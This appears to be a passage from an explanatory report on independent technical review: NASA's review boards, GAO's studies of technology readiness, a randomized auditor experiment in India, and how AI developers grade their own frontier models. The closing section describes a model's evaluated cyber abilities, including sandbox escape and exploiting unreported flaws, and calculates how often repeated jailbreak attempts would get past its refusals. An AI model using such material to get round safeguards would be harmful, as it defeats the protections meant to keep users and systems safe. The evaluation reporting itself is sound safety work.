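An antenna engineer who works at the satellite's host center can serve on the board if neither she nor her part of the center directly supports the project. General support that the center gives to all its projects doesn't count as direct support. An engineer in the mission directorate can serve only if someone states in writing that the board needs his expertise and can't get it from another candidate, and if his supervisors are outside the project's chain of command.

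Under these rules, the antenna engineer may still have a stake in the satellite, because her center may gain staff and prestige if the project continues, even though her own office is not involved. NASA partly addresses this by requiring an outside chair and at least some participants who are independent of the host center.

NASA is less strict about previous involvement in the design. Any member except the chair may also sit on the project's internal review board. A member could accept the radar's cooling design at an internal review in March and judge it again as an independent reviewer in June. She would know the design better than a newcomer, but her independence would be doubtful under IEEE's technical test, because she would have to admit her own mistake to report a problem she had missed in March.

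### How NASA screens for financial conflicts

Civil servants file a financial disclosure form every year, and a NASA legal office must clear them before they start work on a board. If the antenna engineer owns shares in the radar company, the directorate can replace her, ask her to sell them, or seek a waiver, which NASA's Administrator must sign.

Contractors fill in a different form, which a contracting officer checks. If the form shows a possible conflict, a NASA lawyer advises on it. Combined holdings of up to $15,000 by a contractor, their spouse and young children generally need not disqualify the contractor. NASA may also let a contractor serve but keep them away from the work of the company involved. The Decision Authority can approve a written finding that a contractor's expertise outweighs a conflict, which seems unwise when the Decision Authority also runs the directorate that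 wants the satellite.

NASA doesn't always follow its own conflict-of-interest rules for these boards. Auditors from the NASA Office of Inspector General tried to check whether 46 chairs and members had been properly cleared, but NASA couldn't produce many of the records (*NASA’s Standing Review Board Practices*, 2025). One civil servant had certified himself without a lawyer's review. Two contractors that supply board members used their own questionnaires instead of the required form, which NASA had left out of its 2023 handbook. The missing records make it hard for NASA to show that its boards are free of conflicts, though they don't prove that any member had one.

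### Three types of board and the advisory-committee law

Federal law affects who can join in a board's conclusions. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally covers groups that advise federal agencies and include people from outside the government. It requires a charter, balanced membership and, as a rule, public meetings, which would be awkward for a board that discusses a company's confidential designs.

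NASA's early boards didn't comply with this law. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Final Memorandum on the Standing Review Board for the Orion Crew Exploration* (2008) found that the board for Orion, a capsule for astronauts, met the legal definition of an advisory committee, but NASA hadn't set it up as one. A later audit by the same office looked at six boards in Constellation, the program that included Orion, and found that people with conflicts of interest held 21 of the 66 places filled from outside the federal government. The share ranged from 13% to 46% depending on the board.

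The law's effect can be seen in the three types of board that NASA now uses.

| Type | Role of civil servants | Role of outside experts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil service consensus board | Members | None | A common position |
| Civil service consensus board with expert support | Members | Consultants, who supply analysis but don't help form the board's position | A common position of the civil servants |
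| Non-consensus mixed board | Members | Members | Individual views, with no common position |

A NASA standing review board can be a consensus board of civil servants, a consensus board of civil servants supported by outside experts, or a mixed board of civil servants and outsiders who each report their own findings. All three types probably fall outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act, because it exempts committees made up entirely of federal employees and generally doesn't apply to people who advise as individuals. NASA prefers the two consensus boards. It argues that civil servants know its policies and culture better, and that members discuss disagreements more usefully when they have to reach a consensus. It typically uses the mixed board when it can't find the expertise it needs among civil servants.

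Oddly, the people with the fewest career ties to NASA have the least say in a board's common position. A university cooling specialist could write the best analysis of the radar module and still have no part in deciding whether the board calls it a serious problem. The civil servants may find her analysis convincing, but they don't have to mention it prominently.

A mixed board, whose members report individually, can also be more informative than NASA's preference suggests. If eleven members are content and the only cooling specialist thinks the module will overheat, a consensus report may describe a moderate concern. Individual reports would show the Decision Authority that the member who best understands the problem is alarmed.

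Relying on civil servants also has a practical drawback. In the 2025 audit's survey, 31 of 112 respondents told the NASA Office of Inspector General that their regular duties didn't leave them enough time for board work. NASA agreed to consider whether it needs its preference for civil servants in every discipline.

### One preliminary design review

NASA expects a project's critical technologies to be at TRL 6 by the preliminary design review, which leads to Key Decision Point C. The board's work on the radar satellite would go roughly as follows.

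| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| About six months before | The board's leaders and the project agree on the data the board will need |
| 100 days before | The board gets access to existing cost and schedule data, some of it incomplete |
| 30 to 90 days before | The chair judges whether the project is ready to hold the review |
| 60 and 20 days before | The project delivers updated, then final, cost estimates, schedules and lists of risks |
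| At the review | Engineers brief the board and answer questions |
| Within 48 hours afterwards | Members submit individual reports, and the chair sends officials a one-page summary |
| Before the decision | The board and the project brief management councils |

If the chair thinks the project isn't ready for the review and the project manager disagrees, the Decision Authority settles it. The project may also split the review into two parts, the first mainly on technology and the second, up to six months later, on cost and schedule.

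At the review, a board member asks why the vacuum test stopped at 55 °C. If the answer doesn't satisfy her, she can submit a "request for action" asking the project to test the panel at 70 °C. The chair can reject a request that is outside the review's scope. Otherwise the project must reply in writing, and the request stays open until she accepts the reply. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to successively higher officials. This gives an adviser useful power, because a project manager can't dismiss her question just by calling it an ordinary engineering matter.

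The board can also show what the untested module might do to the budget. At this stage, a project costing more than $250 million has to calculate its joint confidence level, the probability that it will finish the remaining work both on time and within budget. The board adds its own estimates of risk to this calculation. Suppose the project calculates a level of 70%, assuming the module works, but the board thinks there is a 30% chance of a heat problem that would cut the level to 20%. The overall level then falls to 55% (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 20%), which may matter even to an official who doesn't care much about TRLs.

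The project team hears the board's preliminary findings before NASA's senior managers do, and the project manager gets the chair's one-page summary before the chair discusses it with the convening authorities. The team then prepares its response. It might accept the 70 °C test, propose a larger radiator or argue that the board has overestimated the risk.

The board and the project next go to the host center's management council and then to the mission directorate's council. A Category 1 project would also go to an agency-wide council. The final council considers the board's findings, the project's response, and the advice of NASA's technical authorities, who are engineers and safety specialists outside the project's management. It makes a recommendation, and the Decision Authority signs a memorandum recording the decision.

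He can approve the satellite even if the board rates its technical approach yellow, perhaps because the larger radiator is cheap or because missing a launch date would cost more than a redesign. The board's advice still gives him a clear account of the risk, as long as nobody weakens it before it reaches him. In a 2023 NASA survey, participants worried that briefings before the decision gave officials a chance to soften a report or change its context.

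### The finding that Congress still requires

A federal law, 51 U.S.C. 30104, sets a test for NASA much like the one Congress removed from the Pentagon's Milestone B rules in 2024. Before NASA signs a development contract for a program with a life-cycle cost above $250 million, its Administrator must determine that the required technologies "have been demonstrated in a relevant laboratory or test environment". At least 30 days before signing, the Administrator must also send two congressional committees a report explaining the basis for the determination.

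The requirement that NASA report in advance is stronger than anything in the Pentagon's rules. It gives the congressional committees that oversee NASA a month to ask about the radar module before the agency signs the contract, whereas Congress used to learn about a Milestone B waiver only after it was granted.

The technical standard is less demanding than NASA's own. A component at TRL 5 could pass, as it could have under a literal reading of the Pentagon's old test. Because Congress also used the word "laboratory" here, a very literal reader might accept TRL 4. The Administrator could argue that it is enough for the satellite's modules to have worked in a vacuum chamber, even though nobody has tested them at 70 °C.

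The test doesn't require an independent reviewer either. But the Administrator must also determine that the program complies with all of NASA's relevant policies, which include the requirement for a standing review board. This gives the board some indirect support in law, though NASA writes those policies and can change them or adapt them to a project. A definition in a separate section on cost analysis, 51 U.S.C. 30307, also implies that the preliminary design is independently assessed before a project goes further, but it doesn't specify who should do the assessment or how.

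### The closure of the Independent Program Assessment Office

NASA's Administrator set up the Independent Program Assessment Office in 1996 to organize independent reviews, so that NASA could be more confident in its promises to deliver missions on time and within budget. The office lasted almost twenty years and had its own staff. It wrote the first handbook for standing review boards and managed the boards.

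NASA closed the office in October 2015 and gave its work to the mission directorates and centers. The associate administrator wanted to make managers more accountable. Each directorate would now organize the reviews of its own projects and be responsible for the results.

GAO was concerned about the change, and ten years later NASA's Office of Inspector General warned that it could let directorates "grade their own homework". NASA had created a chief program management officer in 2022 to support the boards, with four staff and two people on loan. But the officer has no separate budget and can't make a directorate follow the handbook.

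The 2025 audit examined 30 programs and projects and found many gaps:

- Eleven of the 30 had no signed terms of reference before the board's first review.
- In 29 of 72 reviews, the chair's summary wasn't finished within 48 hours.
- For 53 of the 72 reviews, the auditors couldn't tell from the records whether the project had delivered its data on time.

The late summaries may not matter much, since a board can take three days to write a good page. The missing data records are more worrying, because a board can't do much with a cost model it receives the night before a review. Of the 125 people who answered a survey question on this, 59 said missing or late information had harmed a review.

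In the same survey, five of 23 chairs and 12 of 109 members said they had felt pressure to change a score or recommendation. Six of 30 chairs and review managers said they had felt inappropriate or excessive pressure over whom to select. Most respondents reported no such pressure, but a project needs to influence only one chair, who writes the summary that senior officials read first.

These figures don't establish that closing the office caused the problems. The auditors chose the 30 projects by judgment, not at random, and didn't compare them with projects from before 2015. Some chairs probably also felt pressure when the old office ran the boards. And 100 of the survey's 137 respondents felt strongly that boards had identified significant problems that projects had missed or played down, though many of those respondents had served on boards and were judging their own usefulness.

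NASA accepted eleven of the audit's twelve recommendations and part of the other. It declined to give the chief program management officer a larger oversight role. Its acting associate administrator replied that the officer already gave board members an independent channel for their concerns, and that NASA would consider the matter in a broader review of its governance.

NASA's case for the 2015 change has some merit, because a directorate head who is in charge of a review may take its findings more seriously than criticism from a distant office. But NASA could make the directorate head responsible for answering the findings without giving them a say in who sits on the board. For example, the chief engineer and chief financial officer could choose the chair, while the directorate funded the review and wrote the response. This would be a small change, because both officials already take part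 in the discussions.

### The James Webb telescope

The James Webb Space Telescope shows that mature technology doesn't guarantee a sound budget. In 2007, shortly before NASA moved to single standing boards, reviewers from outside the project concluded that the telescope's new technologies were ready, including lightweight mirrors that had to keep their shape at extremely low temperatures and a folding sunshield about the size of a tennis court.

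In 2009, NASA committed to launching the James Webb Space Telescope in 2014 at a cost of about $5 billion. By 2011, the estimated cost had risen to about $8.8 billion and the planned launch had slipped to 2018. The telescope launched in December 2021, at a total cost of about $9.7 billion.

An independent panel examined the overruns in 2010 and blamed budgeting and management more than technical performance. Later delays came partly from the difficulty of assembling and testing the whole observatory and from workmanship errors at the main contractor. The telescope has worked very well since launch, so the 2007 reviewers seem to have been right about the technologies, but they weren't assessing what it would cost to turn those technologies into a telescope.

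A standing review board has a better chance of answering that question because, like the Pentagon's technical risk assessments, it examines more than technology. Webb's technology review may still have been worthwhile. If the mirrors had been immature in 2007, the overrun could easily have been worse.

### Mars Sample Return and two other missions

A broad review can still reach the wrong conclusion. OSAM-1 was a NASA mission to refuel a satellite in orbit. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, the project's standing review board concluded in February 2022 that it met every criterion for its critical design review, the check before full-scale manufacturing. The board also noted that the schedule was aggressive and that some subsystems were less mature than they should have been, which seems inconsistent with meeting every criterion.

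Two months later, NASA raised the cost from $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion and delayed the launch, which had been due by September 2025, to December 2026. A separate independent review board later recommended stopping the project, partly because the commercial space industry no longer needed what the project would demonstrate. NASA's management council agreed in February 2024.

The board for Psyche, a mission to a metal-rich asteroid, correctly named the schedule as the project's largest risk. The project still missed its 2022 launch, mainly because its guidance and navigation software arrived late, and the spacecraft launched 14 months behind schedule. Investigators of the delay recommended that NASA track the board's technical requests until the board was satisfied with the response. NASA's handbook already required the person who made a request to approve its closure, so either the project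 hadn't followed the rule or the board member had accepted a reassuring answer too soon.

Mars Sample Return had both a standing review board and a separate independent review. NASA and the European Space Agency planned to land near samples collected by the Perseverance rover, launch them into Mars orbit, and have another spacecraft bring them to Earth. In December 2020 NASA estimated the program would cost between $3.4 billion and $4.9 billion. By September 2022, two months after the program completed its system requirements review, the estimate had risen to between $5.9 billion and $6.2 billion.

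NASA's science directorate convened an independent review board in 2023 because of growing technical, schedule and cost concerns. Unlike a standing board, this kind of panel has a specific task and disbands when it finishes. The 2023 board put the cost at $8 billion to $11 billion. The low end of that range was almost 30% above the previous year's highest estimate.

The 2023 panel also criticized the earlier reviews, finding that the program had struggled to give all its main parts a thorough independent review. It recommended treating the lander, the rocket that would leave Mars and the system that would capture the samples as separate projects, each with its own standing board and cost estimate. This makes sense because a dozen or so people can't examine three difficult machines as carefully as one, and problems in one part are easy to miss in a single estimate for the whole program.

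Greater independence alone does not explain the 2023 panel's higher estimate, since the directorate that ran the program also convened the panel. The panel had the advantage of coming later, when the cost had already risen and the program was known to be in trouble. Its members also had no earlier approval of the program to defend, whereas a standing board that changes its mind may have to explain why it was satisfied last time.

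After the panel reported, NASA paused the mission and began looking for a different design. In May 2025 the agency's budget request proposed canceling it.

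## Evidence on maturity grades and independent review

Supporters of independent readiness assessments often argue that programs that start with immature technology tend to overrun. They also argue that an independent assessor gives better grades, or that programs turn out better when they have one. Either claim could be true without the other. A radar company's engineers might grade their own module accurately, and an accurate grade might still be a poor predictor of the radar's cost. A fair amount of evidence supports the claim about immature technology, but there is little direct evidence about independence.

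### GAO's 1999 study

GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) examined 23 technologies that companies and the Pentagon had built into new products, comparing each technology's readiness level at the start of product development with what happened afterwards. Four of the products show how the two were related.

| Product | TRL when product development began | Cost growth | Schedule slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche, an Army scout helicopter | Engine and rotor at 5, infrared sensor and avionics at 3 | 101% | 120% |
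| Brilliant Anti-Armor submunition, an Army weapon that glides down and seeks out tanks | Acoustic sensor at 2, four other technologies at 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | Solar cell array at 6 | None | None |
| Ford's Jaguar car | Adaptive cruise control and voice controls at 8 | None | None |

The difference is large, but both successes were commercial products with one or two new technologies each, while both failures were Army weapons with four or five. Voice controls for a car are a much smaller step than a new helicopter, and a car company can sell the car without them if they don't work. So these cases can't show whether the Army programs overran because their technologies were immature, because they were more ambitious, or because the Army was a different kind of customer. They were a good reason to look at more programs.

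### Fifteen programs, then seventeen

In 2018, GAO statistically compared 15 weapon programs that had reached production to see whether those that had followed its recommended practices had done better. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019) repeated the comparison with 17 programs, leaving out ships. Two practices were associated with better results.

| Practice completed before development started | Cost change if completed | Cost change if not | Schedule growth if completed | Schedule growth if not |
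|---|---|---|---|---|
| All critical technologies at TRL 6 or higher | −5.4% | +24.0% | 21.5% | 42.8% |
| Preliminary design review | −0.5% | +65.6% | 33.5% | 80.5% |

On average, programs with reasonably mature technology cost slightly less than planned but still took about a fifth longer. The other programs cost almost a quarter more than planned.

GAO called the analysis exploratory and warned that the sample was small and the programs unlike one another. A few bad programs can greatly shift the average in such a small sample. If eight of the 17 programs lacked mature technology, one program that doubled in cost would add 12.5 percentage points to that group's average, so two such programs could account for most of the 29-point difference in cost.

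Some of the results could also be due to chance. GAO accepted a difference as significant at the 90% confidence level, so about one comparison in ten will pass even if a practice makes no difference. If GAO tested all eight of its main practices against both cost and schedule, it made 16 comparisons and should expect one or two false positives. The 2018 analysis had identified a third useful practice, releasing at least 90% of the design drawings before the critical design review, but that result did not hold up a year later, after GAO had added only two programs. The result for technology maturity did hold up, but most of the programs were presumably the same ones, so this was not an independent replication.

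The sample also included only programs that had reached production. If officials cancel some programs earlier because their technology is immature, the sample omits the worst cases and the true relationship is stronger than in GAO's figures.

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2008), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk, and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, also found that past NASA programs that started at a lower TRL slipped further behind schedule on average. They proposed using this relationship to decide how mature a design should be for a given schedule risk. This is sensible for a planner setting a schedule margin for many missions, who mostly needs the average, but it is much less useful to the manager of a single mission.

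### Whether immaturity causes the overruns

Programs that mature their technology early may also be better run in other ways. A manager who insists on a test at 70 °C before development probably also asks for realistic cost estimates and resists late changes to requirements. In that case, the test could predict a good result without causing it.

Differences in management alone could produce a large gap in overruns between programs with mature and immature technology. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ten programs are well managed and never overrun, and ten are badly managed and always overrun by 30%. Eight of the well-managed programs mature their technology early, but only two of the badly managed ones do. The ten programs with mature technology then overrun by 6% on average, because two of them are badly managed, and the other ten overrun by 24% on average. The gap is 18 percentage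 points, even though maturity has no effect on overruns in this example.

GAO's own results give some reason to suspect this. The preliminary design review was associated with a 66-point difference in cost, compared with 29 points for technology maturity. A program that holds its reviews on time is probably disciplined in general. GAO compared average results for one practice at a time, so its analysis can't separate the effect of mature technology from everything else that careful programs do.

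A program's ambition is another possible explanation. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the F-15EX fighter started with all its critical technologies at TRL 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. The F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft the Air Force has flown for decades, so it would probably have gone more smoothly than an entirely new fighter no matter who graded its technologies.

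Some programs' results also had little to do with technology. Mobile Protected Firepower, a light tank later called the M-10 Booker, had no new technologies when it entered production, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2023), but the Army ended the program in 2025. The Sentinel missile entered development with one immature technology and 14 approaching maturity. A comparison like GAO's could therefore count it as an immature program that overran, even though most of its cost growth came from launch facilities.

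Individual cases are easy to misread in the other direction too. In 2019 GAO reported that the Navy's Infrared Search and Track, a sensor for fighter aircraft, was the only one of 15 programs to have followed all three of its recommended production practices, and that its cost had hardly changed. In 2022 the Navy delayed the sensor by three years because 20% to 30% of the manufactured components did not meet specifications. GAO then pointed to a different practice, a prototype test that the program had skipped before its 2012 design review. That explanation may well be right, but nearly every program skips at least one of GAO's practices, so an auditor can find a skipped one in almost any program that fails.

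Maturity probably still has some effect of its own. Engineers who learn during full development that a radar module overheats, for example, must redesign the parts around it. The F-35 fighter and a set of Air Force satellite communication terminals both started development with technologies that were little more than laboratory assemblies. By 2019, the F-35's costs had grown by 51% and it was 62 months late, while the terminals' costs had grown by 31% and they were 96 months late. GAO described both as extreme cases, and they are what one would expect if immature technology causes cost growth and delay. The 29-point difference is probably an upper estimate of maturity's own effect, although errors in the grades could mean that the true effect is larger.

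Those errors matter because GAO mostly relied on the programs' own answers to a questionnaire. If some programs claimed TRL 6 when they had only reached TRL 5, GAO would have put them in the wrong group. Suppose mature programs stay on budget and immature ones overrun by 40%. If a quarter of the programs that claim to be mature are not, the "mature" group will overrun by 10% on average, and the measured difference between the groups will be 30 points instead of 40.

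The question of cause matters more for some uses of the grade than for others. Officials setting aside reserve funds for the radar only need the grade to predict an overrun. A rule that keeps the radar out of development until it reaches TRL 6 is justified only if the extra work to reach that level prevents an overrun. Such a rule can also make the grade a worse predictor, because it gives badly run programs a reason to do the minimum needed for the grade.

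### How many programs mature their technology in time

Between a quarter and a third of major defense programs entered development with technology below TRL 6. Very few reached TRL 7, the level GAO prefers. The weapon program counts below exclude programs where the question did not apply or GAO had no answer. The NASA figures come from GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* (2024).

| Programs | Reached TRL 6 in time | Reached TRL 7 in time |
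|---|---|---|
| Major defense programs, 2019 report | 24 of 33 (73%) | 3 of 33 (9%) |
| Major defense programs, 2023 report | 20 of 31 (65%) | 3 of 28 (11%) |
| NASA major projects with critical technologies, 2024 report | 9 of 11 (82%) | Not NASA's standard at this point |

"In time" means before development started for the defense programs and by the preliminary design review for the NASA projects. The fall from 73% to 65% between the two defense reports may not reflect a real change, since GAO reviewed different sets of programs and a difference of two programs would account for most of it.

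All these shares depend on what each program chose to list as a critical technology. In the 2019 report, only 18 of 51 programs used a definition that covered need, novelty and risk, the three most common elements. A program with a narrow definition will look more mature, as the Columbia-class submarine did. A program that lists no critical technologies drops out of the count.

The 2026 weapons report concentrates on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for systems that a program can prototype or field within five years. These programs are legally separate from major defense acquisition programs, even when they cost as much, so the law on independent technical risk assessments doesn't cover them. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that took this route between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies, some of them at TRL 3 or 4. Seven of the eight programs on the route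 at the time of the report still had immature technologies.

The figure of 18 in 40 is not comparable with the figures in the table because GAO has not classified TRL 6 consistently. In 2026 it counted a technology at TRL 6 as immature unless it was for a satellite, whereas its 2019 statistical analysis put programs at TRL 6 in the better group.

Eleven middle-tier programs also started without identifying any critical technologies. The Army did not identify those of its XM30 combat vehicle until seven years after putting it on the fast route, and then found several of them immature. GAO recommended that the department require programs on fast routes to start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. The department agreed in July 2026, about a year and a half after Congress had dropped the certification for major programs. If the department follows through, its technology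 rule for fast-route programs could be stricter than what the law requires of major programs.

### NASA's overruns

NASA's record shows why a high share of mature technologies doesn't reliably keep projects within budget. GAO's *NASA* (2026) reports that the 18 major projects in development had accumulated nearly $4.7 billion in overruns and 14 years of delays. The Orion capsule accounted for almost 75% of the overruns, and the other 17 projects together accounted for roughly $1.2 billion. Most of the 18 reported no new overrun or delay during the year.

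Overruns are similarly concentrated over the longer term. GAO found in 2025 that three of the 53 projects in its analysis of NASA's record since 2009 had produced almost half of all the overruns. This makes it less reassuring that nine of eleven projects reached TRL 6, because an overrun on Orion's scale in one of the other two could cost more than the nine successes save. The projects also assessed their own readiness, and no outside grade is reported for comparison.

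A few very large overruns also make it hard to learn from NASA's history whether maturity or independent review helps, because the answer would depend heavily on which comparison group Orion fell into. Staff cuts will make future comparisons harder. NASA lost nearly 22% of its civil servants in 2025, and 25 of its 36 major projects reported effects from the cuts. If those projects overrun in 2028, the cause may have little to do with their TRLs at the preliminary design review.

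### When two assessors disagree

The claim about independence depends on different assessors giving different grades. GAO thinks they often do, because scientists, program managers and systems engineers judge readiness differently. But very little published research measures how often two teams with the same evidence assign the same TRL.

Agreement between assessment teams would not be difficult to measure. Suppose two teams separately grade 100 technologies, and each gives TRL 5 to half of them and TRL 6 to the rest. They would agree on about 50 by chance. If they agree on 80, they have reached 30 of the 50 possible agreements beyond chance, which is a Cohen's kappa of 0.6. If kappa were low, a single team's TRL would not be very reliable, however independent the team. A high kappa would mean that the definitions are clearer than the radar dispute suggests.

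The Army is developing M-SHORAD Increment 3, a new missile system to protect moving troops from aircraft. The program office's own assessment found some critical technologies less mature than the contractors, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, had reported, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026). Supporters of outside review would predict a difference in this direction.

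The program office was independent of the contractors, but it had a stake in the program and so had its own reasons to want a high grade. It still gave a lower grade than the contractors did, which suggests that even a partly independent assessor can correct some optimism. But GAO reported the disagreement without explaining it, so the contractors may have been right, or the two sides may have graded different versions of the hardware. One case also can't show how often program offices give lower grades than their contractors, especially since GAO has no disagreement to report when the two agree.

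### Did the 2009 law help?

The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 required a review by the research and engineering office before Milestone B. If independent review helps, programs that started afterwards should have done better, and for several years they seemed to. GAO tracks programs that began after the Pentagon put this act and other reforms into practice in 2010. Its earlier assessments found that the combined costs of these programs had fallen, but by 2019 it reported cost growth in the same group.

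The early success was probably due in part to the programs' age. Problems such as an overheating radar have had little time to appear in a program that started three years ago, so new programs nearly always look better than old ones. The later cost growth is not strong evidence against independent review either. GAO blamed it on programs that had applied its recommended practices inconsistently, including some that accepted immature technologies at the start of development. The law still allowed a decision authority to waive the technology certification. The reforms also changed cost estimating, contracting and much else, so comparing programs from before and after 2010 cannot isolate the effect of one review.

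A convincing study would compare similar programs with and without independent assessors, then check later which assessments were right. Nobody appears to have run such a study for weapons or spacecraft. The best experiment on auditors' independence comes from pollution control in India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports high pollution may lose the customer.

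Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the plant could not withhold payment.
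- Technicians made surprise visits to measure some of the same chimneys and drains again, and auditors knew that this could happen.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of readings for particulate matter (soot and dust) exceeded the legal limit. In the repeat measurements, 59% did. Many of the false reports were just under the limit, which poor equipment does not easily explain, because faulty instruments should produce errors both above and below it.

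The changes made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. The plants then cut their pollution, which was the outcome the regulator cared about, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. Because the researchers chose the plants at random, these results can't be explained the way GAO's comparison might be, by good programs simply doing everything better.

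### From a chimney to a radar

The experiment is strong evidence that assessors can report much less truthfully when the party under review picks and pays them, but weaker evidence about how much independence would improve a technology readiness assessment.

The largest difference is that a pollution auditor measures something with a correct answer, which a technician can measure again, while a readiness team also has to make judgments. Some of the team's work can be checked in the same way. If the radar company reports that its panel lost 6% of its power at 55 °C, somebody else can test the panel in a chamber. But the developer and the sceptical reviewer accepted all the measurements and disagreed about whether 50 modules make a subsystem. Measuring again won't settle that, so an assessor who slants her judgment is much harder to catch than an auditor who invents a reading.

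This could make independence either more or less important for readiness grades. If nobody can detect when an assessor shades a grade, it matters more that she has no motive to do so. But the gains in Gujarat may have come largely from the surprise visits and the pay for accuracy. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the main result can't show what random assignment and central payment would have achieved alone. If most of the gains came from the visits, an independent readiness team whose work nobody checks might improve grades very little.

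The motives also differ. The Gujarat auditors depended on the plants for business, and at least some of them must have known that their reports were false. A salaried Pentagon engineer has less to gain, and most inflated TRLs probably come from people who sincerely believe in the technology. Paying reviewers centrally would not correct that optimism, but assigning them at random might, because it would stop program managers from filling panels with optimists.

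The fall in pollution also depended on the regulator's power to fine or close plants, which meant that a more truthful report gave a plant a reason to clean up. A truthful TRL 5 gives the radar company a similar reason to mature its technology only if the decision authority might refuse or delay the program because of that grade. Since December 2024, the law has required the authority only to consider whether the technology has been demonstrated, so more accurate grades may now change less than before.

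The Pentagon could run a version of the experiment itself by picking some technologies at random from its assessments each year, giving the same evidence to a second team that had not seen the original grades, and comparing the results. Weapon programs are too few and too varied for a good trial, but there are many more technologies than programs, and Sentinel alone had 18 critical ones. Grades from one program would tend to be wrong in the same direction, so the department would need to sample across many programs, and it might take several years to collect enough grades. The department would then know how often outsiders disagree with a program and, once development had gone further, whose grades had been more accurate.

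## Who grades frontier AI models now

AI developers mostly grade their own models. The leading companies write their own lists of dangerous abilities, test new models for them, and decide what to do if a model crosses a threshold. Outside groups test the models too, but usually on terms the developer has agreed to, and none can veto a release.

A program manager gains from a high TRL, but an AI developer's incentives are more mixed. A high score for reasoning or coding attracts customers, while a high grade for a dangerous ability brings delays and restrictions. The same skill can lead to both results, because a model that is good at finding flaws in software can help repair a system or break into it.

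### OpenAI's grade for Astra

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets its thresholds in a document called the Preparedness Framework. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, it concluded that the model had. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

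- It can find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks that use them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI began with ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from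 an ordinary user account.

OpenAI chose the stricter grade, although a sceptic could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, just as the radar developer argued that 55 °C was hot enough. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. This is some evidence against the simplest worry about self-grading, that a company will always find a reason to stay below its own threshold. It is only one case, though, and OpenAI had incentives to grade strictly. A lower grade would have been hard to defend if customers had later found the same abilities, and a Critical grade advertises an exceptionally capable model.

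The decision to release Astra depended on a further judgment, which OpenAI also made itself, that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI's other layers, such as classifiers that monitor requests, must therefore stop many of the requests that the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI did not say what failure rate for all the layers combined would make a model too dangerous to release.

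At the Pentagon, different people usually do the grading, certifying and approving, even if some of them share a boss. OpenAI did all three for Astra. It used outside testers to look for ways around the safeguards, but it didn't name anyone outside the company whose agreement it needed.

### Anthropic's grade for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has its own labels for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 covers abilities relevant to making known weapons, and CB-2 covers abilities relevant to making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model's release on September 22, reports on the model's tests. In it, the company treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

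Anthropic based this grade partly on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. Anthropic believes those weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic had similarly compared Claude Opus 5 with Mythos 5 and found that Opus 5 posed no greater risk.

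Comparisons like these save time, but they can hide gradual change. Suppose each new model is 5% better than the last on some measure of weapons expertise, and a total improvement of 50% would cross the threshold. Every comparison would show only a modest difference, but the ninth new model would cross the threshold (1.05⁹ is about 1.55). Anthropic also checks a list of disqualifying weaknesses, which protects well against this problem as long as the list stays the same.

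A developer that writes its own thresholds can change them without anyone else's consent, whereas changing the Milestone B test required an act of Congress. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons. The changes may well be improvements, since a threshold written before anyone has seen a capable model can turn out to be badly worded.

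Anthropic partly separates the people who test its models from the people who decide. According to the commentator thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6* (February 2026), one team tested the model, another criticized the results, a Responsible Scaling Officer received them, and the chief executive made the decision. This resembles what IEEE calls internal checking. The August risk report also includes a review by Claude of one of the report's risk assessments. Such a review may well catch a gap in an argument, but it adds no independence because Claude is Anthropic's own product.

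### The outside testers

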